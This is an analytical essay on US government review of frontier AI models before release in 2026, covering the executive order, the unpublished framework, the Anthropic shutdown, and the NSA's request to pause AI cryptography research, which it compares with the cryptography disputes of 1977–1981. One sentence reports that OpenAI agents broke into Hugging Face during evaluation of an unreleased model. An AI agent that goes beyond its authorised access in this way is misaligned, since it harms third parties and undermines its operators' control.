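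In June 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reports. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the *Journal*'s explanation, a growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI kept testing but had not resumed publishing by November, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. It had no permanent director and an annual budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the AP that CAISI staff had begun reporting informally to a White House office. The administration has also renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

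### What Executive Order 14409 set up

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos, which was unusually good at finding flaws in software, only to selected partners, so that they could strengthen their defenses before it became more widely available. The White House then drafted an order that would give the government access before such partners. It canceled the signing ceremony hours beforehand, after calls from David Sacks, its former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) reports that opponents feared the review would slow American developers and could become a licensing system. On June 2, twelve days after the cancellation, Trump signed a revised version that cut the government's access from 90 days to 30.

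Section 3 of the order, which appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave a group of agencies 60 days to build the review. They had to develop a classified test of a model's hacking ability and set the score at which it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's code-breaking and electronic intelligence agency, decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The agencies also had to design a framework under which a developer could choose to:

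- ask the government whether a model in development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- help the government choose those partners, who would use the model early to protect critical infrastructure.

Many news reports described the period as 30 days before public release, but it ends when the developer gives the model to its trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer.

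The order is also narrower than the CAISI agreements, because the classified test covers only hacking. The order's definition would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen.

The order disclaims any authority under Section 3 for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but officials keep the powers they have under other laws. The law firm Wilson Sonsini noted that a covered model would be a strong candidate for export controls. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue under it if a review ran past 30 days.

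The companies welcomed the order. OpenAI said within days that it would comply, and Sam Altman wrote that the order "gets the balance right". Anthropic called it "an important step". Tillipman gives ordinary reasons for this, including that the companies expected to help write the terms and that joining a voluntary review is a good argument against a compulsory one.

### The unpublished framework

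The White House presented the finished framework on August 4 to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, all of which agreed to it, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The companies had already marked up a draft. They could not photograph or scan the final version, so they are working largely from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

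The test and the threshold are classified, but Trump's order did not classify the framework. An official told Axios that the White House would not necessarily publish material just because it was unclassified (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). On September 10, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House still had not released the framework.

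What the public knows therefore comes from people who attended the briefings or heard about them. Most of it appeared in Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026):

- **Which models.** A covered model is closed-source (the developer keeps its code and weights private), has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".
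- **Open models.** The framework leaves them out and does not restrict them after release.
- **Security.** During the 30 days the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does.
- **Reviewers.** Officials from several parts of the administration take part, and no single agency runs the review.
- **Timing.** Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are as close to release as possible.

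A person familiar with the framework told Axios that its definition of a covered model amounts to "you know when you're making a new" frontier model. Large developers may find that workable, because everyone at the briefing knows which models are the most capable. A smaller company has no way to tell whether it is close to the line. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported that firms the White House did not brief may stay out because they know too little about the terms.

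The review leaves out open models because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. But the exclusion also covers the Chinese open models that worry Washington most. Some developers of open models fear that customers will come to prefer closed models because they see them as "government-approved". The exclusion also happens to exempt the developers with the best free-speech argument against a review, because publishing a model's code and weights is much closer to publishing a document than selling access to a chatbot is.

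Under the timing rule, the review begins when a model is almost ready to launch. That would be too late to prevent an incident like the one in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while the company was evaluating an unreleased model. The limits on employees' access might help, if Nolan is right that they apply to the developer's own staff, but only for the 30 days. The final version also included no process for reporting incidents to the public.

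The NSA wants access to more models than the framework appears to cover. In August, its deputy director said the agency sought access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

### The Anthropic shutdown and the GPT-5.6 delay

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department cited national security and told Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department's letter came without warning, and the public could read it only after Bloomberg published it on June 16. A customer, Legion Legaltech,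 sued on June 23. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* described the government's legal basis as novel and uncertain. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

The letter was a binding order with no formal connection to the voluntary review. No public evidence shows that officials mentioned it when they asked companies to join. Officials hardly needed to mention it, because the companies negotiated the framework in July, weeks after the government had shown it could take a leading product off the market overnight. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress look at how the shutdown might affect companies' willingness to comply with the order.

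OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, in stages. According to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), only approved organizations could use it for two weeks. The agencies had not yet finished the framework, so there were no agreed rules for when the review began or what would justify extending it. It is unclear how much of the delay OpenAI chose and how much officials requested. De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, believes the process in those weeks relied on government pressure and on the companies' likely calculation that resisting would be worse for them than complying.

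### Reports of rejected models

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published by Axios on December 6, made the stronger claim that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down. The article is based on a week of conversations in Washington and San Francisco. VandeHei wrote that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models" and compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime".

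The article names no models, companies, dates or legal authority, and it quotes no official on the rejections. It is also unclear what "rejected" means, because nobody has the power to approve or reject a model under the June order. The word could describe several quite different events:

- The NSA warned a developer about a danger, and the developer decided to delay or change the model.
- Officials asked a developer not to release a model and hinted at consequences if it did.
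- The Commerce Department or another agency issued a binding order that nobody has made public.

"Pulled back" may refer to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in which case the public already knew about two of the "several" models. Outsiders cannot easily check this. OpenAI said its own tests led it to cancel Astra 6.1 in September, and nothing public suggests otherwise. But a cancellation after a call from the NSA could look the same to the public.

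The article is still broadly credible. The NSA had the access, the companies had agreed to the reviews, and VandeHei reports that the administration had asked the companies to pause work on breaking encryption. The NSA has probably influenced some releases, but it is much less certain that it has forbidden any.

### Whether the request was a threat

*Vullo* bars officials from using threats to suppress speech, so it matters what they asked for. A company that reluctantly handed over a model for testing would have no First Amendment claim, even if an official had been rude. If officials had pressed the company to withhold a model, it might have a claim, provided courts treat the release or the output as speech.

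If a court did reach the question, the four factors that judges use to identify coercion would not all favor the same side:

| Factor | The order and the framework | The reported rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and tone | Polite, with an express statement that no license is required | Unknown |
| Authority over the company | The NSA cannot license or fine a developer, but other agencies in the process have binding powers | Depends on who made the request |
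| Whether the company perceived a threat | The companies praised the order in public | Unknown |
| Mention of consequences | None in the order | Unknown |

Authority is the factor that most favors a developer. The Commerce Department, which helped develop the framework, had shut down two models in June. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which excluded Anthropic in March. In October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* lists among the force's leaders the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's risk memo on Anthropic. The force is not known to run the reviews, but a company that disappoints one of these officials still has to deal with the others.

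The companies' public praise is weak evidence against coercion. Executives often deny that anyone coerced them, and in the Backpage case the Seventh Circuit ruled against the sheriff despite such denials. Even so, a court would probably treat the order and the framework as a lawful request, since officials attached no penalty to refusing. Telling a developer to withhold a model or face another letter like the one of June 12 would be much closer to a threat. The official could answer that warning a company about a real legal power is allowed, but that defense would be weak if the power did not exist. The doubtful basis of the June letter therefore matters for the later requests.

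Customers are in a worse position than they were in June. Legion Legaltech could point to a letter that named the models and explained why it had lost access. A customer waiting for a model that officials had quietly discouraged would have to prove, under *Murthy*, that a particular official caused the delay. The customer would most likely never learn that the model existed.

### How buying power could make the review compulsory

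Tillipman thinks the compulsion will come from purchasing. The government is the largest buyer, writes the purchasing rules and decides who may compete for federal business. "Voluntary" means something different to a company that depends on such a customer, and the leading developers all want more federal work. They had also watched Anthropic's contract dispute turn into a government-wide ban. She describes three ways in which the review could become a condition of selling to the government:

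- **Congress could require it.** A law known as Section 508 already makes agencies buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Vendors found it cheaper to build one accessible product than to maintain separate federal and commercial versions, so the standard spread.
- **The executive branch could write it into purchasing rules.** FedRAMP, the government's security program for cloud services, began as guidance from the White House budget office. It soon became a practical requirement for selling to agencies, and Congress later put it into law.
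- **Individual buyers could ask for it.** An agency could give a bidder extra credit for having gone through the review, and later make it a minimum requirement. A large contractor could demand the same of the developer that supplies its model.

Agencies can use the last route without announcing it, and Tillipman expects them to because they cannot judge a frontier model's hacking ability themselves. An official choosing between two models will prefer the one that government experts have examined. CAISI had already agreed in March 2026 to help the General Services Administration evaluate models for USAi, the platform on which agencies try out AI. Three days after the June order, Trump told defense and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with his AI policies for national security.

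Her account of how federal standards harden is convincing, although no agency appears to have made participation a contract term so far. Courts that read the Procurement Act narrowly might also reject a term covering every model a vendor develops. Federal contract revenue alone does not explain why the companies agreed so quickly. In the earlier example of a developer with $30 billion in revenue, a 30-day delay cost about $250 million, more than twice what the federal contract brought in. The actual cost may be lower, because the developer can use those weeks for its own final tests. But fear of losing much more than a contract is a better explanation, and Anthropic's experience in March and June had given developers good reason for that fear.

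### De Mooy's five questions

Critics of the review generally object to how it is set up rather than to testing itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, complained that a rulebook for protecting the public "doesn't work" if only technology companies know its contents. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the process a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary than anything from the Biden administration. Representative Lori Trahan, whose bill would assign the review to a civilian agency, objected to burying it in the national security establishment.

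De Mooy begins by conceding that reviewing frontier models before release is reasonable in principle, since governments have reviewed other technologies with military uses for decades. She proposes five questions that a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer:

| Question | What is publicly known | What De Mooy proposes |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | The leaked definition, with its main terms undefined | Unclassified categories of capability, so that a developer can predict a review before training ends |
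| How long can a review last? | Up to 30 days, with no known rule for when the period starts or what follows it | A fixed maximum, then release unless the government invokes a specific legal power |
| Who gets early access? | Roughly 100 organizations, chosen by unpublished criteria | Published criteria |
| How can a developer challenge a decision? | The order creates no right to do so | Written reasons, a way out of the restriction, and an appeal to another authority |
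| What will the public learn? | Very little | Yearly statistics, unclassified summaries for Congress, and prompt notice of any restriction |

De Mooy answers the argument for secrecy by pointing to export rules on encryption, which for decades published the key lengths that triggered controls while the government's own methods stayed secret. A similar published threshold for AI might use the amount of computing power used in training, as some laws and bills do. De Mooy points out that developers can stay below such a threshold, and that further training that uses little computing power can make a model more dangerous without crossing it. She would therefore use the threshold only to decide which models need a closer look.

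Some of her proposals resemble what the Supreme Court has required of censors. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Court struck down Maryland's system for approving films before they could be shown. It held that a censor must either approve a film within a short, fixed time or go to court, and that a judge must decide quickly. If a court treated the release of a model as speech, a review with no deadline and no appeal would be very hard to defend.

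The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) focuses on the NSA director's role in both helping to set the standard and deciding which models meet it, which leaves nobody with the relevant expertise in a position to catch a mistake. The federation proposes that government-funded research centers, such as the one MITRE runs, assess the evaluation standards. These centers already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. Tillipman would instead have CAISI publish the standards and let the NSA contribute the classified details in a confidential annex.

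VandeHei is more favorable. He calls the government's handling of the encryption discoveries "smart, proactive thinking" and argues that only the NSA has the expertise and staff to test the best models. His case on expertise is strong, given CAISI's budget and vacant leadership. Companies can also admit an alarming discovery more easily to a discreet agency than to a regulator that has to publish it. But his evidence does not show that the NSA stopped the right models, or that it let the dangerous ones through only after the developers had fixed them. He himself writes that it is "not entirely clear" why officials keep the heavier scrutiny secret.

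### Whether this amounts to a testing requirement

The review partly meets the first sample requirement, that developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities before release. The leading American developers have agreed to take part, and the government's testers may be better than the companies' own at finding some dangers. But the formal test covers only hacking, open models are exempt, and developers can decline to take part. Nothing known about the framework requires a company to fix the problems testers find.

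The voluntary review let the White House avoid Congress. The agencies produced a working framework two months after the order, whereas a bill could have taken years, and Trump could not have created a binding requirement by order without a statute to support it. Avoiding the First Amendment was not a good reason to choose this route, because testing carries the least First Amendment risk of the three sample requirements if mandated directly.

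Moving quickly had several drawbacks. CAISI's public reports stopped, so people outside the government now know less about the dangers of new models than they did in May. A statute would have fixed who must take part and how long a review lasts, and a court could have enforced both. The next president can also end the review by signing another order. Most seriously, if VandeHei is right, officials have gone beyond testing models to influencing which ones are released. Control over releases is the part of a licensing system most open to constitutional challenge, but because the influence here is informal, nobody outside the process has anything to challenge.

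Since September the White House has also relied on its accord with the companies. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the signers agreed on December 3 to hire, by the end of the month, an external auditor to monitor model safety, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by January 31, 2027. The auditors would work for the developers, and the dates are no more binding than the accord.

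The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, would make review compulsory by requiring developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the reviews would cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as cyberattacks. On De Mooy's question about time limits, the bill would give the NSA 30 days, with a possible extension of another 30, and let a developer release its model if the government missed the deadline.

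The bill would also generally require developers to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model, and a developer would challenge that requirement as a prior restraint. Congress could remove most of the risk by requiring the tests and the access but letting the developer decide whether to release. A company could then lawfully release a model that had failed the review, but it would know what the government had found.

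## Requests to hold back cryptography research, 1977–1981 and 2026

The NSA decides which models qualify for the pre-release review. It has reportedly also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on breaking encryption. Testing a model is conduct, but this request affects what researchers find out and whether they publish it. A similar dispute between the agency and academic cryptographers in the late 1970s led to a voluntary system for reviewing the cryptographers' papers.

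### The letter, the secrecy orders and the legal opinion

The US government had long had a near monopoly on advanced cryptography, but by 1977 university researchers were developing powerful encryption methods of their own. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) scheduled several papers on these methods for a symposium. Joseph Meyer, a member, wrote to warn the institute that the presentations could expose it and the speakers to prosecution under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. The government treated cryptography with defense uses as a munition, so exporting it required a license. Meyer gave only his home address, but he turned out to work for the NSA.

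Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982) recounts that the IEEE went ahead. Faculty advisers presented some graduate students' papers so that the universities would provide legal backing. The government took no action, and the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied that the agency had tried to suppress scholarship. He cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had written on his own initiative. If that is right, the letter was not jawboning, although its recipients could not easily have known this.

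The government then issued two binding secrecy orders. In October 1977 a foundation affiliated with the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a professor there. Six months later the Patent Office invoked the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 and told Davida that he faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed the principles of his invention to anyone but federal agents. The office did not explain why, say how long the order would last or tell him how to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for an inexpensive voice scrambler. Both cases caused an uproar, and the government withdrew the orders in June and October 1978.

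Meanwhile, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, had advised President Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, on the arms export rules. These rules required a license to export cryptographic information, and officials could treat explaining a method to a foreigner as an export. The office concluded in *Constitutionality Under the First Amendment of ITAR Restrictions on Public Cryptography*, dated May 11, 1978, that this licensing was an unconstitutional prior restraint because it lacked meaningful safeguards. It later explained that the opinion concerned ideas that private scientists had developed without government supervision or support.

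The government had more leverage over researchers it funded. In 1980 the NSA reviewed grant proposals that Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of the widely used RSA encryption system, had sent to the National Science Foundation. The agency warned that publishing the likely results would seriously harm national security, and suggested that they seek NSA funding instead. The foundation funded both proposals. Adleman's award required him to submit any results that might need classification and to delay publication for up to 60 days while officials reviewed them. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Rivest worked, thought this term was unnecessary because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. It negotiated different wording, and Rivest got his grant in September 1981.

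### The 1981 plan for voluntary review

In 1980 the American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group to find a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They considered compulsory review and rejected it, partly because they had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy the NSA needed. They also expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a voluntary system. Their plan worked as follows:

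1. After consulting the technical societies, the NSA would decide which subjects it wanted to see papers on.
2. It would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal.
3. It would return each manuscript promptly and explain, as far as it could, any change, cut or delay it wanted.
4. An author who disagreed could ask for a review by five people, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
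5. Authors and journals could ignore the result.

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers this way and found national security problems in two. Wallerstein reports that the parties resolved both to everyone's satisfaction, but he does not say what the authors changed.

Taking part placed little burden on authors, since the NSA read the paper at the same time as the journal and had to give reasons. Davida, a member of the group, cast the only vote against the plan. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems. He also feared that a voluntary system would be the first step toward a compulsory one and that the NSA would cite the group's report to justify controls. Some mathematicians outside the group also objected. Landau, in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, compared prior review to the loss of freedom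 physicists had experienced at Los Alamos, where the United States built the first atomic bombs.

The 4% figure is weaker evidence of success than it looks, because it covers only papers that authors chose to submit, and an author with an alarming result had the most reason not to. No author is known to have refused a change the NSA insisted on, so nobody learned how the agency would have responded. The NSA also worried that a "blockbuster" paper containing a radical breakthrough might slip through, and thought the risk would grow as private companies drew more researchers into the field. Friction with academics continued, and in 1996 the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* still listed prepublication review and the NSA's checks on conference papers among its causes.

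### What is known about the 2026 request

Much of the encryption on the internet depends on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse, such as multiplying two large prime numbers. A large enough quantum computer could reverse some of them, so the National Institute of Standards and Technology has issued "post-quantum" standards that depend on different mathematics. Most experts expected to have until the 2030s to switch.

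On December 3, 2026, *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency also wanted them to confine any further work to a small team coordinating closely with it. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the newspaper's account to unnamed people familiar with the matter. Neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied the request.

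VandeHei gave a similar account three days later, also without naming his sources. In his version, the two companies and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. It is unclear whether every company paused.

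On December 2 the NSA announced that AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security" of some encryption systems, and warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read later. In a joint statement with two other agencies, it said the advances did not yet pose an immediate and widespread threat. WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems* reports that eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the government's call to adopt the post-quantum standards. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* quotes Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who told reporters "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid".

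None of these officials identified the affected systems. Two unnamed people told the *Financial Times* that the findings did not compromise RSA-2048, which protects websites, banking and email. But Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had been in touch with the AI companies about the findings, and he suggested a wider risk. Gongora's *Digital security* reports that when someone on X asked what was affected, Prince answered, "Assume anything that uses RSA or elliptic curve cryptography". Both accounts could be right, since a discovery can make a system less secure without breaking it, and Prince may have just wanted people to upgrade quickly.

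On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods or exact discovery timelines, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not mention a request to pause or announce a pause, and they argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The news agency AFP wrote that the companies "appeared to confirm" that their testing continues (*Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat*, Khaleej Times, 2026).

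OpenAI had already restricted some of this work itself. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that its chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solutions might break cryptography. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption*, he warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet", and some work continued on a "need to know" basis. Chen sent his message in mid-November, around the time of the NSA's reported request. Nothing public shows whether one led to the other.

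### Goldwasser's case against slowing research

The essay that the companies cited, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), is by Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner who helped found modern cryptography. She welcomes closer coordination between AI developers and security agencies, and thinks researchers should delay publishing a discovery that threatens systems in use while others work on a fix. But she opposes slowing discovery itself, for two reasons. Cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried and failed to break it, so less research gives them less reason to trust it. And no one can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as the article discloses, but neither argument depends on that.

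Events support her second argument. Two competing companies independently found weaknesses within months of each other, so a third could probably do the same. The December warnings also support her first argument, because nobody could have issued them if the companies had not been looking for weaknesses.

The best argument for a pause is that someone could steal a written attack and use it without repeating the research. A small team with tight security reduces that risk. The reported request would have allowed such a team, so Goldwasser and the NSA may disagree more about who should take part in the research than about whether it should continue. More than 20 cryptographers urged AI developers to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had spent. Details of failed attacks help anyone choosing a replacement system, and a team that reports only to the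 NSA might never publish them.

The companies had already been deciding case by case what to publish. In July Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a post-quantum signature standard. The attack cut the estimated effort of cracking HAWK's smallest version by a factor of about 67 million, and HAWK's designers withdrew the candidate the next day, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*. On November 30 Anthropic published four theoretical papers on the mathematics behind the current post-quantum standards, after sharing drafts with outside cryptographers and the government. The mathematician Elliot Glazer called the weeks of secrecy "shameful" because they fed rumors about a harmless result, according to the blogger thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. The findings that the companies kept back, unlike these, affect encryption that people rely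 on now.

### What a binding order would have faced

The reported request has two parts, and the companies' silence about their methods is a third kind of restraint that the government might want. An order would face different objections to each:

| What the government might order | Speech objection | Other obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Stop using models to look for attacks | Moderate, because running a model is conduct but the purpose is to gain knowledge | No statute clearly gives the NSA this power |
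| Limit the work to a small team that coordinates with the NSA | Moderate to strong, because it restricts who may discuss the research | The same |
| Do not publish the findings | Very strong, as a prior restraint | The secrecy law for inventions applies to patent applications, and a company need not file one |

The objection to the third order does not depend on whether an AI model's output is speech, since a paper that a company's researchers decide to publish is plainly the company's own expression. In a later opinion, *Constitutionality of Proposed Revisions of the Export Administration Regulations*, the U.S. Department of Justice's Office of Legal Counsel advised that a licensing system would probably survive only if it applied narrowly to exports likely to cause grave harm, the test from the Pentagon Papers case. The opinion also notes that the government would have more freedom to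 punish a harmful disclosure afterward. Punishment would do little to limit the harm, however, once a working attack on the internet's encryption had been published.

Export controls are the most likely basis for an order, and the Commerce Department had used them against Anthropic's models in June. In 1999 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that encryption source code, as cryptographers use it, is expression and that the export rules on it were an unconstitutional prior restraint. That decision is no longer binding. In *Defs.' Opposition to Pls' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a later brief in the same dispute, the government described it as one that "no longer exists".

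A court might still block publication of a practical attack. A method for forging bank transactions or reading medical records would be at least as immediate a danger as the hydrogen bomb article that a judge blocked in 1979, although in that case the government could rely on a statute about nuclear secrets. A company's lawyers would quote the three agencies' finding of no immediate and widespread threat against the government, which would have to explain that the threat is limited because the method is secret.

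### Whether the NSA only persuaded

Under *Vullo*, the NSA could ask the companies to stay silent as long as it did not threaten them. No report mentions a threat, but developers had learned that a request from Washington might be hard to refuse. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in August officials told leading developers that the government would review their new models. That sounds less optional than Trump's June order. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group first, Sam Altman told staff that the government had asked for the limited release, according to two unnamed people cited by The Information. He called it the best path to a wide release as soon as possible.

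The companies' conduct in December suggests that they did not feel coerced. Two days after the *Times* report, they publicly endorsed the argument against slowing research, which a frightened company would be unlikely to do. They also had strong reasons to keep the attacks secret, since their customers and their own systems depend on the same encryption. On the available evidence, a court would probably consider the request lawful persuasion. The wording of the private conversations, which only the participants know, could change that.

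A lawsuit is unlikely. The companies could sue most easily, but they say they are working closely with the government. An OpenAI researcher who is no longer allowed to work on these problems is following an employer's instruction, and the First Amendment does not restrict private employers. An outside cryptographer who wanted to read the findings would need standing, which under *Murthy* requires linking a particular official's request to a particular company's silence. Because the companies are withholding the dates of their discoveries, the cryptographer could not show that the request came first.

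Authors in 1981 were better protected because they knew that the NSA had objected to their paper, could ask for reasons and could appeal to a panel on which the agency's appointees were a minority. A similar panel, this time with security clearances, could check whether the companies are withholding too much. Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It* calls for independent review groups that would issue short, regularly updated statements separating what is known from what must stay confidential. Such a group could also schedule each finding for publication once most users had switched to safer systems.

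### When voluntary restraint works

The two episodes share several conditions that made voluntary restraint possible, though not to the same degree:

| Condition | 1981 plan | 2026 request |
|---|---|---|
| Few people to persuade | A few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year | Two companies, and perhaps Google |
| Shared alarm | Weak, since the study group accepted the need for secrecy only as a working assumption | Strong, since the companies reported the weaknesses themselves |
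| A credible agency | The NSA knew the subject, but many researchers distrusted it | The NSA knows the subject, and the companies had worked with it for months |
| A narrow subject | Papers in areas that the NSA had listed | Attacks on widely used encryption |

Whether researchers share the government's alarm probably matters most in whether they agree to hold back. The IEEE was warned of prosecution in 1977 but held its symposium anyway, because its members did not think they were endangering anyone. OpenAI restricted its researchers because Chen saw the danger himself. The government's aims had also changed. In the 1970s the NSA worried partly that foreign governments would adopt codes it could not break, while academics wanted better codes for everyone. By 2026 the NSA and the companies both wanted people to replace weak encryption.

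Their interests still differ in one respect, because the NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. A team that reports to it would give it early knowledge of attacks on systems that everyone uses. The agency's public push for new encryption suggests it was not trying to keep weaknesses in the old encryption for its own use, but a foreign government or company has less reason than OpenAI to trust it.

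Other fields seldom meet all these conditions. Wallerstein thought in 1982 that the plan would be hard to copy because other fields had more researchers and no agency with the NSA's skill. A request to hold back research on dangerous pathogens, for example, would have to reach universities and companies in many countries, and no single agency could judge all the results.

Even in cryptography, holding back research only delays it. American developers cannot bind laboratories abroad, as OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged in their statement. They also cannot control what people do with models downloaded to their own computers. The Free Press Journal notes that OpenAI has released downloadable models, and that a researcher who found a flaw with one could post it publicly. A safeguard on a commercial service would not prevent that.

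OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, and Cloudflare brought its deadline forward from 2029 to 2027. The American and British target for everyone else is the start of 2031. A method of breaking current encryption would therefore have to stay secret for about six months to protect the fastest companies and about four years to protect the slowest. Switching will not protect encrypted data that adversaries have already copied, because they can store it until they are able to decrypt it.
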